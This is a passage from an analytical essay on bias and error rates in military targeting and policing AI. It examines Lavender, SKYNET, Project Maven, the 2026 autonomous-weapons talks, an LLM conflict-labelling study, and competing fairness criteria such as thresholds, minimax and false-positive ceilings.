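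This advice is sound for detention. An army could have learned from the COMPAS dispute to check scores separately for each group, to ask what its records measure, and not to use a tool for a purpose it wasn't designed for. François-Blouin describes a military version of the last mistake, in which an army takes a system trained on one conflict into another with different fighters and insignia.

The comparison has limits, partly because military operations are, as Deeks describes them, less regulated and harder to oversee. ProPublica could examine COMPAS because Florida gives the public wide access to government records. American defendants also have lawyers who can challenge a score. Journalists rarely get comparable access to military intelligence, and interned civilians may never learn that a score exists. Armies also face opponents who change their phones and routines to avoid detection,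 so a proxy may stop working within a month.

A more basic difference is that a judge deciding on bail may consider what a defendant is likely to do, while an attacker has to decide whether someone is a combatant or a civilian now, and what that person is doing. A 90% chance that a civilian will join an armed group next year may be relevant to internment, but it is not a ground for attack. Even a perfectly calibrated score for that risk would therefore not establish whether the person is a lawful target.

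### The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from which the expert group started when it met in Geneva in 2026, said that states should do what they can to avoid and reduce both people's tendency to over-trust machines and "unintended bias", for example in training data.

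The draft did not define bias, name any groups or say how large a difference would be acceptable. The definition matters because SIPRI's report covers only bias that is systemic and unfair to a group, while Colijn and Podar (2024), in *The issue of bias*, include any flaw that makes a system's estimate differ from the true value. By their definition, the detector with equal rates of 70% is more biased than the original, because it counts 35 of 50 people, while the original counts 45. They also complained that an earlier version of the draft mentioned only two kinds of bias, in data sets and in people's reliance on automation.

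The draft's bias provisions were recommendations, and at the March session Stop Killer Robots asked states to make them binding (*Box IV*, 2026). By the end of the session, more than 70 states supported negotiations based on the draft, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Most of the argument was about human control, not bias. The United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

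On 4 September the group adopted a report by consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant breakthrough but argues that this wording leaves important questions open. Because the wording depends on what a combination of components can do, it might include sensors and analysis software that only feed information to a weapon.

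That ambiguity affects which systems a rule on bias would cover. A narrow reading of the report's description would exclude decision support systems, such as software that recommends targets to a commander. Yet SIPRI considers these systems especially prone to leaving civilians out of a proportionality assessment.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a new treaty. Members of the existing treaty met in November to decide whether to begin. Most supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but every decision required consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how Russia and the United States weakened the text over several days, until Russia rejected even the word "negotiate". On 21 November the conference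 agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

States therefore left Geneva with no binding rule on bias in autonomous weapons beyond the general law on attacks. Some campaigners want a simpler rule. In December the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. If armies obeyed it, their autonomous weapons would no longer target a migrant worker mistaken for a fighter or a person surrendering with an unfamiliar gesture. But the ban would not stop an autonomous weapon from attacking a tank when nobody had counted the wheelchair users in the building beside it.

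## What is known about the errors of military systems?

No binding rule makes armies test for bias, and they have published almost nothing about it. No army appears to have released error rates by ethnicity, sex or disability for a system that helps choose targets. The best-known figures come from leaks and press reports, and they measure different things.

| System | Figure | Origin | What it measures |
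|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender (Israel) | About 10% | Anonymous officers | Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged |
| SKYNET (US) | 0.18%, later 0.008% | Leaked agency slides | Share of presumed innocent phone users who were wrongly flagged |
| Maven (US) | About 60% | Press report of army results | Share of objects correctly identified |

Lavender's error figure looks far worse than SKYNET's because the two have different denominators. If 10% of Lavender's flags were wrong, its positive predictive value was 90%, whereas most of SKYNET's flags were probably wrong.

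### Lavender

*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They described a program that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

The officers told Abraham that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people by hand. The staff judged about 90% of the flags correct, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were wrongly flagged, the true share of mistakes was probably between 7% and 14%. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 flagged people would mean 3,700 mistakes. The false positive rate would still be low. If Gaza had 550,000 adult men who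 were not militants, for example, the program would have wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of them.

The sample was large enough to be informative, but the result depends on what the checkers counted as a mistake. One officer said the training data included employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom the officer did not consider militants. Suppose the checkers found 30 mistakes among 300 people but accepted another 45 who worked for the ministry and did no fighting. A stricter definition of a militant would count all 75 as mistakes, raising the error rate from 10% to 25%.

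Officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). That check could catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a male civilian. If 200 of the 3,700 people wrongly flagged were women, removing them would only lower the share of mistakes from 10% to 9.5%.

The officers' account implies that most of the civilian deaths would have occurred even if the target list had contained no mistakes. Fortune (2024) reports that the army was said to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative, and often bombed targets in their homes. If 100 strikes each killed the target and five civilian bystanders, and ten of the targets were themselves civilians, 510 civilians would die. Avoiding the ten mistaken strikes would prevent 60 of those deaths and leave 450.

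The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called its software a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The officers' account is detailed and comes from people with direct knowledge, but nobody outside the army has been able to examine the sample. Without the sample, nobody can tell whether mistakes were more common for groups such as aid workers or people who shared a name with a militant.

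### SKYNET

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched for al-Qaeda couriers among 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan. It looked for phones whose calls and movements resembled those of known couriers. The figures for the program come from NSA slides dated June 2012, which The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces.

The test worked as follows.

1. The analysts had the phones of seven known couriers.
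2. They hid one courier's phone and trained the program to tell the other six apart from a random selection of 100,000 phones.
3. They checked whether the program could find the hidden phone, then repeated the exercise for each courier.
4. They assumed that everyone in the random selection was innocent, so any of those phones the program flagged counted as a false alarm.

At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%. It fell to 0.008% when the analysts added phones mentioned in intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that the higher rate could mean about 99,000 false alarms among 55 million phones. The lower rate would mean 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 such couriers and the program found 500 of them, about 90% of its flags would be wrong even at the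 lower rate.

Seven phones are far too few to measure a detection rate, because finding three or four of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The statistician Patrick Ball, quoted in Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how the agency trained the program.

A population-wide average also does not show who was wrongly flagged. Lorry drivers, traders and reporters travel much more than most people, so their phone records look more like a courier's. If such travellers owned 1% of the phones and accounted for all 4,400 false alarms, their false positive rate would be 0.8%, a hundred times the average.

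The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His job involved travelling to conflict areas and meeting militants. The NSA's records listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, so the agency may have counted his high score as a success, although most people would call it a mistake.

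The analysts were also encouraged that the NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. That is far more than chance would produce, but it shows only that the program's scores matched the agency's earlier suspicions, which may themselves have been wrong.

The slides describe a search for couriers, not a list of people to kill. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that nobody outside the agency knows how it later changed or used the program. The claim that SKYNET may have killed thousands of people therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

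### Project Maven

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses software to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a press report that the software was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. By 2024, Maven was reportedly identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the army's 18th Airborne Corps. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys make the software less reliable.

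These figures combine different kinds of mistake. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the software overlooks many tanks or that it mistakes many tractors for tanks, and only the second error puts farmers at risk. Officials also measure success in ways unrelated to errors. A 2024 case study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Maven helped an artillery unit match the best recent firing efficiency with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.

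Software can also identify an object correctly and still contribute to a civilian's death. During the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, identifies the men inside as three farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. In a test of object recognition, Maven's detection would count as correct. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

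Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

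Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate per strike accounts for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia. Maven may have contributed to both increases by finding more targets, but the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted. The figures are good evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer for civilians, but weak evidence that it made them more dangerous.

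The most serious recent case is the attack on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review of the strike. According to Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since it was only one of the four causes cited.

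Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and the software's exact role was unresolved. If outdated images were a main cause, a test on current images would not have revealed the danger, however accurate the software was, because a program's error rate also depends on the data it receives.

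The American military has since expanded its use of these tools. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. In October the Marine Corps made Maven available to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). No error rates were published with either change.

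### When the attacker decides who was a fighter

To calculate its own error rate, an army must decide which of the dead were combatants. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. When the administration published casualty figures in 2016, it denied treating every military-age man near a target as a combatant.

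To see the effect of such a rule, suppose 1,000 civilian men and 1,000 civilian women live in an area, and strikes kill 60 fighters, all men, along with 30 of the civilian men and 10 of the civilian women. The second column of figures shows what happens if the army records every dead man as a fighter.

| | True figures | Army's records |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians among the 100 dead | 40 | 10 |
| Share of civilian men killed | 3% | 0% |
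| Share of civilian women killed | 1% | 1% |

The rule hides three-quarters of the civilian deaths and reverses the comparison between the sexes. An auditor who used the army's records would conclude that the strikes were biased against women, although civilian men were three times as likely to die. If the army then used its records to train a program, the 30 civilian men would be among the program's examples of fighters.

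Arrest records create a similar problem for police software, but a defendant can at least contest a charge in court. The relatives of someone killed in war may have no way to reach the army to contest how it labelled that person.

Official and independent counts of civilian deaths can differ widely. In 2019 US Africa Command said it had killed 800 "terrorists" in 110 strikes in Somalia and no civilians. Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International told The Intercept (2019) that this was "just not plausible". Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives later figures for the whole campaign since 2007. Airwars estimated between 91 and 167 civilian deaths, while American forces had confirmed five. The reported number of militants killed was between 3,192 and 4,877.

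Civilians were between 0.1% and 0.2% of the dead by the American count, and between about 2% and 5% by Airwars' count. Neither figure is a false positive rate for the choice of targets, because some of the civilians were bystanders. The number of militants killed is also uncertain, and both shares are too low if some of the people counted as militants were civilians.

Official reviews sometimes acknowledge large numbers of civilian deaths. A Pentagon report required by Congress acknowledged more than 140 in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But the records needed for such reviews are becoming harder to obtain. Africa Command has stopped sharing information about civilian harm, Common Dreams reports. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse,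 2026) reports that the Pentagon also cut civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database.

### Language models that label conflict events

Researchers can measure errors more easily in conflict monitoring, a related task that armies do not control. Human rights groups and aid agencies monitor wars by sorting thousands of written reports into categories such as battles and attacks on civilians. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tests whether language models can sort these reports fairly. A monitoring error distorts the record of who harmed civilians, but unlike a targeting error, it does not select anyone for attack.

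Muki and Owolabi took 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon. In half of them the main actor was a state force, such as the army or police, and in the other half a non-state group, such as rebels or a militia. The correct labels came from ACLED, a widely used database whose staff classify reports of political violence. Four of the six models were small and general-purpose. Muki and Owolabi trained the other two, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, on about 81,000 African events from ACLED.

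The table shows the Nigerian results for the label "violence against civilians". Each gap is the figure for state events minus the figure for non-state events, in percentage points, and † marks a statistically significant gap in error rates. Accuracy covers all six event categories.

| Model | Parity gap | Detection rate gap | False positive rate gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 | 97% |
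| AfroConfliLLAMA | −31.7 | −6.6† | −0.8 | 97% |
| Gemma | −18.2 | −1.2 | +2.6 | 65% |
| Llama | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7† | 79% |
| Mistral | −32.3 | −22.5† | −5.3† | 79% |
| Olmo | −32.7 | −12.5† | −7.3† | 76% |

AfroConfliBERT failed statistical parity because it applied the label to state events much less often than to non-state events. But neither of its error rates differed significantly between the two groups, so the test found no clear violation of equalized odds.

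Different base rates explain the disagreement. ACLED classed 273 events in the Nigerian sample as violence against civilians. AfroConfliBERT was nearly always right, so its parity gap of 30.7 points should be close to the true difference, about 153 events out of 500 in each group. A total of 273 and a difference of 153 imply that about 60 of the state events (12%) and 213 of the non-state events (43%) were violence against civilians. A model that made no mistakes would therefore have a parity gap of roughly 31 points.

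Muki and Owolabi nevertheless interpret the gap as bias in favour of the state, and write that it appears in "identical tactical contexts". The parity figure cannot support that, because it compares all state events with all non-state events, regardless of what happened in them. To satisfy parity, AfroConfliBERT would have to mislabel at least 153 of the 1,000 events, by labelling other state events as attacks on civilians, missing attacks by armed groups, or both.

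Parity also does not distinguish good models from bad ones here. Mistral's parity gap is almost the same as AfroConfliBERT's, but Mistral was 22.5 points less likely to recognise violence against civilians when the state committed it, a serious fault in a tool for monitoring human rights. Gemma has the smallest parity gap but is the least accurate of the six models. It labelled 11% of Nigerian battles as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake.

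The pattern reverses in Cameroon, where AfroConfliBERT's parity gap was only 5.8 points but its false positive rate was 8.4 points higher for state events, a highly significant difference. An auditor would therefore worry about the model in Nigeria if they used parity, but in Cameroon if they used equalized odds. If ACLED's labels are correct, the auditor who used equalized odds would be right.

That condition matters because if journalists repeat army statements that describe dead villagers as militants, ACLED may record attacks on civilians as battles. A model trained on those labels would learn the same mistake, yet its measured error rates could still be equal. A large parity gap is therefore a reason to check the labels, though it does not show that the model is biased. The test may also have missed a real difference in detection rates, because only about 60 of the state events were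 violence against civilians.

Muki and Owolabi also tested whether changing words in the reports changed the labels. Replacing one description of an actor with another never changed AfroConfliBERT's label. But most of the replacements they list only swap terms for the state's forces, such as "military" for "security forces". A stronger test would describe the same killing twice, once with soldiers responsible and once with rebels.

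Loaded language had a clearer effect. Across all six models, adding "unprovoked" to Nigerian reports changed 21% of labels, compared with 4% for neutral edits. Adding "violating human rights" to reports from Cameroon changed 67%, but that result comes from only six trials.

### Official principles on bias

Several governments have promised to reduce bias in military AI. The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles in February 2020. One of them, "equitable", commits the department to taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. NATO included a similar principle on "bias mitigation" in its 2021 AI strategy. In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence adopted a principle on "bias and harm mitigation", which requires the people responsible for a system to reduce the risk of unintended bias both when they introduce it and as it changes.

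The American "equitable" principle is now less secure than its NATO and British counterparts. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that rejected models with ideological "tuning" and required officials to align existing AI policy with it. The strategy leaves the principle's status unclear, although checking whether a detector overlooks people in wheelchairs need not conflict with the strategy. NATO kept its principle when it revised its own strategy in 2024. The British principle also appears to remain in force, and a 2024 directive set out how defence teams must apply it.

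None of the three principles defines bias statistically, specifies which groups to compare or requires anyone to publish error rates for those groups. An army could follow all three by testing its software privately and deciding for itself that the remaining differences between groups were acceptable.

Armies have a good reason to keep some test results secret. If an enemy learns that a detector fails in snow or under foliage, it can hide its tanks there. This reason is much weaker for results about civilians. If an army published how often its detector overlooks wheelchair users in staged images, an enemy would learn little about how to hide a tank, but outsiders could check whether the army had kept its promise to reduce bias.

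## Which criteria have been proposed for coercive uses instead?

A rule on bias could be much more precise than these military principles. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. The bill did not pass, and they think equal error rates are the wrong goal. They and other critics have proposed different rules for deciding when a state may act on a prediction.

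### One threshold for everyone

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* defends a simple rule for courts: detain a defendant if the risk of a violent crime is at least c, and otherwise release them. Here c is the cost of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. The value of a policy is then

**value = violent crimes prevented − c × people detained**

Detaining someone with a risk of p adds p − c to this total on average, so it increases the total only if p is above c, whatever the person's race.

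The rule permits large gaps between groups. In Broward County, a single threshold that detained 30% of all defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who would not commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of those who are Black and 14% of those who are white. Supporters of the rule accept these gaps because everyone faces the same standard. They suggest limiting the harm through measures such as raising the threshold for everyone or replacing jail with community supervision. Supervision costs less than jail, though, so c would fall and the court would intervene in more people's lives.

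The main objection is that calculating c requires contested moral judgments. The Public Safety Assessment advises American judges on release before trial. Using preliminary data from a randomised trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found that the tool's advice might be needlessly severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough. Card and Smith argue that no way of valuing outcomes is acceptable to everyone, so any choice is political. People disagree even about how to share out help. In a survey reported in *Learning to be Fair* (2021), Democrats and Republicans both preferred, on average, to give Black clients about half of the free rides, but views varied widely within each party.

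This is a reason for elected politicians rather than a software company to set c. It does not refute the rule, because any threshold implies some view of how bad the mistakes are. But civilians on the other side of a war suffer much of the harm from mistakes and have no vote on c.

### The worst-off group first

Minimax fairness drops the demand for equality and tries to help the group with the highest error rate. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, develop the idea, which Martinez and colleagues had proposed earlier. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the error rates for each group, developers should choose the program that minimises

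**max(e₁, e₂, …, e_K)**

Diana and colleagues train such a program in rounds. Each round gives more weight to the groups with the highest error rates and produces a new version of the program. The final program picks one of these versions at random for each prediction.

A minimax program never has a higher error rate for any group than the best program with equal error rates. Suppose the best equal program misclassifies 20% of each group, while a minimax program misclassifies 20% of one group and 12% of the other. Making the minimax program's rates equal would mean levelling down, because the second group's rate would rise to 20% and the first group's would not fall. The method can also protect overlapping groups, such as Black women, whose false positive rate in the British database test was nearly twice the average for Black people. The finished program doesn't need data on which group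 a person belongs to.

The rule can impose large losses on other groups for a small gain to the worst-off one. Coercive uses raise two further problems. An overall error rate gives a missed suspect and a wrongful arrest equal weight, but if developers minimise only false positives, they can reach zero by flagging nobody. Random selection among versions could also give two people with identical records different results, which would be hard to justify to the one whom police arrest.

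### A ceiling on false positives

A ceiling requires every group's false positive rate to be at or below a fixed limit, γ:

**FPR ≤ γ for every group**

Diana and colleagues describe a version that minimises total errors within this limit. The evaluators of the Corsight cameras took a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 from police guidance, and Mittelstadt and colleagues' call for minimum standards is similar. An agency can meet a ceiling without making any group worse off.

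Large inequalities can remain below the ceiling, as they may have done with London's cameras. A ceiling on the error rate also does not limit the number of errors. At 1 in 1,000, a program that scored 550,000 civilian men in a war zone could wrongly flag 550 of them as fighters. A limit that is reasonable for a brief stop may be far too high for an attack.

### The three rules at one checkpoint

These rules can lead to different settings at the checkpoint described earlier, where 10 of the 100,000 people in group A and 40 of the 100,000 in group B are wanted. Suppose the software now labels each alert strong or weak.

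| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alerts: correct, false | 6, 10 | 24, 10 |
| Weak alerts: correct, false | 3, 90 | 12, 90 |
| Chance that a strong alert is right | 38% | 71% |
| Chance that a weak alert is right | 3% | 12% |

If missing a wanted person is nine times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for a stop in both A and B is a 10% chance that the person is wanted. Officers should therefore act on every alert in B but only on strong alerts in A.

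Under minimax, the best policy is the one with the fewest mistakes in the worse-off group. If officers act only on strong alerts, there are 14 mistakes in group A and 26 in group B. If they act on every alert, there are 101 in A and 104 in B, and if they ignore every alert, there are 10 in A and 40 in B. Acting only on strong alerts is therefore best by this criterion, because the worse-off group has 26 mistakes rather than 104 or 40.

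A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 permits all these settings. Police who wanted to find as many people as possible without exceeding it would act on every alert.

| Rule | Alerts that officers act on | Innocent people stopped in A and B | Wanted people missed in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold of 10% | Strong in A, all in B | 10 and 100 | 4 and 4 |
| Minimax | Strong only | 10 and 10 | 4 and 16 |
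| Ceiling of 1 in 1,000 | All | 100 and 100 | 1 and 4 |

The minimax result depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose instead that a missed person counts as nine needless stops and both groups must have the same setting. Acting only on strong alerts then gives a weighted total of mistakes of 46 in A and 154 in B, while acting on every alert gives 109 in A and 136 in B. Minimax now selects acting on every alert, although this lowers B's total by only 18 and raises A's by 63.

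If each group can have its own setting, the original minimax rule does not determine which setting to use in A, because both 10 and 14 mistakes are below B's 26. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes minimising the highest error rate first and then the second highest. Under this rule, officers would ignore every alert in A, and all ten wanted people there would get through.

Under the single threshold, officers can treat weak alerts differently only if they take account of a traveller's group, which American and British law would probably forbid if the groups were racial. If they ignored group membership, only 15 of the 195 weak alerts (8%) would be correct, so officers would act only on strong alerts.

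### The whole effect on a disadvantaged group

The legal scholar Aziz Huq, a co-author of *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, later proposed a broader test. Huq (2019), in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice*, argues that false positive rates leave out most of the harm that criminal justice does to Black Americans. Jailing a parent can harm a child whether or not the parent would have offended again, and about one in four Black children in the United States has had a parent in jail or prison. Huq would instead calculate

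**net effect on the minority = its benefits, including protection from crime − its costs, including harm to families and neighbourhoods**

A policy raises a racial equity concern if this figure is negative. Huq accepts a single threshold for serious crimes, because the direct costs and benefits are much larger than the effects on other people. For minor offences, the effects on other people may be as large as the direct ones, and they fall more heavily on Black communities, which may justify a higher threshold for Black suspects. The costs in this table are invented, and the threshold is the total cost divided by the benefit.

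| | Benefit of preventing the crime | Direct cost of detention | Wider cost, white and Black suspects | Threshold, white and Black suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violence | 100 | 20 | 1 and 3 | 21% and 23% |
| Minor offence | 10 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 30% and 50% |

The same difference in wider costs changes the threshold by two percentage points for serious violence and by twenty for a minor offence.

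Huq acknowledges two practical obstacles: nobody has good data on the wider harms, and American courts would probably strike down the separate thresholds. Huq blames the law for the second obstacle, but a police department would still have to obey it.

There is also a moral difficulty, since a policy can benefit a minority overall while placing heavy burdens on some of its innocent members, such as young men whom police search repeatedly to protect their neighbours. Huq thinks this may be important but doubts that it is a question of racial equality. Someone searched ten times might reasonably want a limit on false positives as well.

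The test is harder to apply outside ordinary policing, because it assumes that most crime occurs within racial groups and therefore that the people who bear the costs also get the protection. Huq would generally reject a national security policy that greatly benefits the majority by crushing a small religious minority, even if the total benefits exceeded the costs. In war, enemy civilians seldom gain any safety from an attack, so the test would condemn almost every attack that harms them, including many that the law of armed conflict permits.

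### Refusing to predict, or offering support

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson argues that the problem lies in prediction itself. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate program will predict more arrests of Black people in the future. Adjusting its output does not change the conditions that led to those earlier arrests.

1. Officials should decide which risk matters, such as serious violence, and check whether the data represent it fairly. If they don't, officials must not use the prediction to justify coercion. Nor may they predict something easier to measure, such as any arrest.
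2. If the data are good enough, officials should respond to high risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible.

The first step would probably rule out predicting drug crime from arrests, but perhaps not violent crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matches what victims report. The second step makes false positives much less harmful, since a person flagged by mistake gets help they did not need. But help can turn into surveillance, as seems to have happened with Chicago's list of potential shooting victims. Help may also be no use against someone who is about to attack.

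Some scholars propose abolishing algorithms in criminal justice, according to *Racializing Algorithms*. Mayson disagrees, arguing that judges without algorithms would still predict who is dangerous, and their reasoning would be harder to examine. In *When They Hear Us*, Okidegbe agrees with critics of the current tools but argues that as long as algorithms remain in use, reformers should consider redesigning them to counteract racial inequality.

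Mayson's reply to abolitionists is persuasive about bail, where a judge has to decide whether to release someone even if no software is used. It is weaker when software makes a new kind of coercion possible. Without live face recognition, police could not check every passer-by against a watchlist of several thousand people. An army without a program like Lavender might never have produced a list of 37,000 suspected militants. In these cases, a ban could reduce the number of people exposed to force, though some dangerous people would also go undetected.

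### What outsiders would have to see

Each proposal requires different evidence. Labelled test data are cases in which the examiner knows the right answer, such as photographs of volunteers.

| Proposal | What an outside examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | The value of c, logs of scores and decisions, later outcomes, and access to the program |
| Minimax | Labelled test data for every group, and a way to test alternative programs |
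| Ceiling | Labelled test data for every group, and logs of the settings in use |
| Huq's test | Records of who faced coercion, crime surveys, and research on families and neighbourhoods |
| Support or non-use | Purchase and usage records, and evidence of what happened to people whom the program flagged |

A ceiling on each group's false-alert rate is the easiest criterion to check. If 3,000 innocent volunteers from a group cause no false alerts, the examiner can be 95% confident that the group's rate is below 1 in 1,000. Software with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of passing this test.

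Comparing groups usually takes more data. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard formula for the number of people needed from each group to detect a difference between error rates e₁ and e₂:

**N = ½ × [z / (arcsin √e₁ − arcsin √e₂)]²**

For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, z is about 2.8. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000 takes about 8,400 innocent people from each group. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose ranking programs by N, with a larger N meaning less bias.

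An examiner applying minimax must measure a program's error rates and also find out whether another program would do better for the worst-off group. NIST's comparisons of face recognition algorithms provide some of the evidence needed for this comparison.

Even complete logs of scores and outcomes may not reveal discrimination under a single threshold. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* describes a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. The official uses criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores those records for white defendants and gives them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the official detains only Black defendants. An examiner would have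 to inspect the scoring program to find out what information it left out.

### Checking secret systems

Secrecy prevents the public from making these checks, but an examiner with security clearance could make some of them. Britain already lets inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office see secret surveillance records. An intelligence agency could let a similar body test its face-matching software on volunteers and publish only whether each group's error rate was below the ceiling. The examiner would need to know the size and make-up of the real watchlist, since both affect that rate, but the public would not.

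Giving an examiner security clearance does not help when nobody knows the right answers. The NSA had only seven known couriers for testing SKYNET, and an examiner with full access to its files would have had the same seven. Lavender's reported error rate depended on what army staff counted as a militant. The first three proposals are therefore unreliable for programs that guess who belongs to an armed group. They are more useful for a detector that looks for civilians near a target, because testers can stage images with known numbers of people, including wheelchair users.

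Huq's test depends less on an army's cooperation, because researchers can interview families and count deaths themselves. A ban may be harder to verify, since a weapon can look the same with its targeting software on or off. Mayson's first step, proposed for criminal justice, offers another way to deal with missing evidence. If it applied in war, an army that could not show that its data fairly identified fighters could not use the program's prediction to justify an attack.
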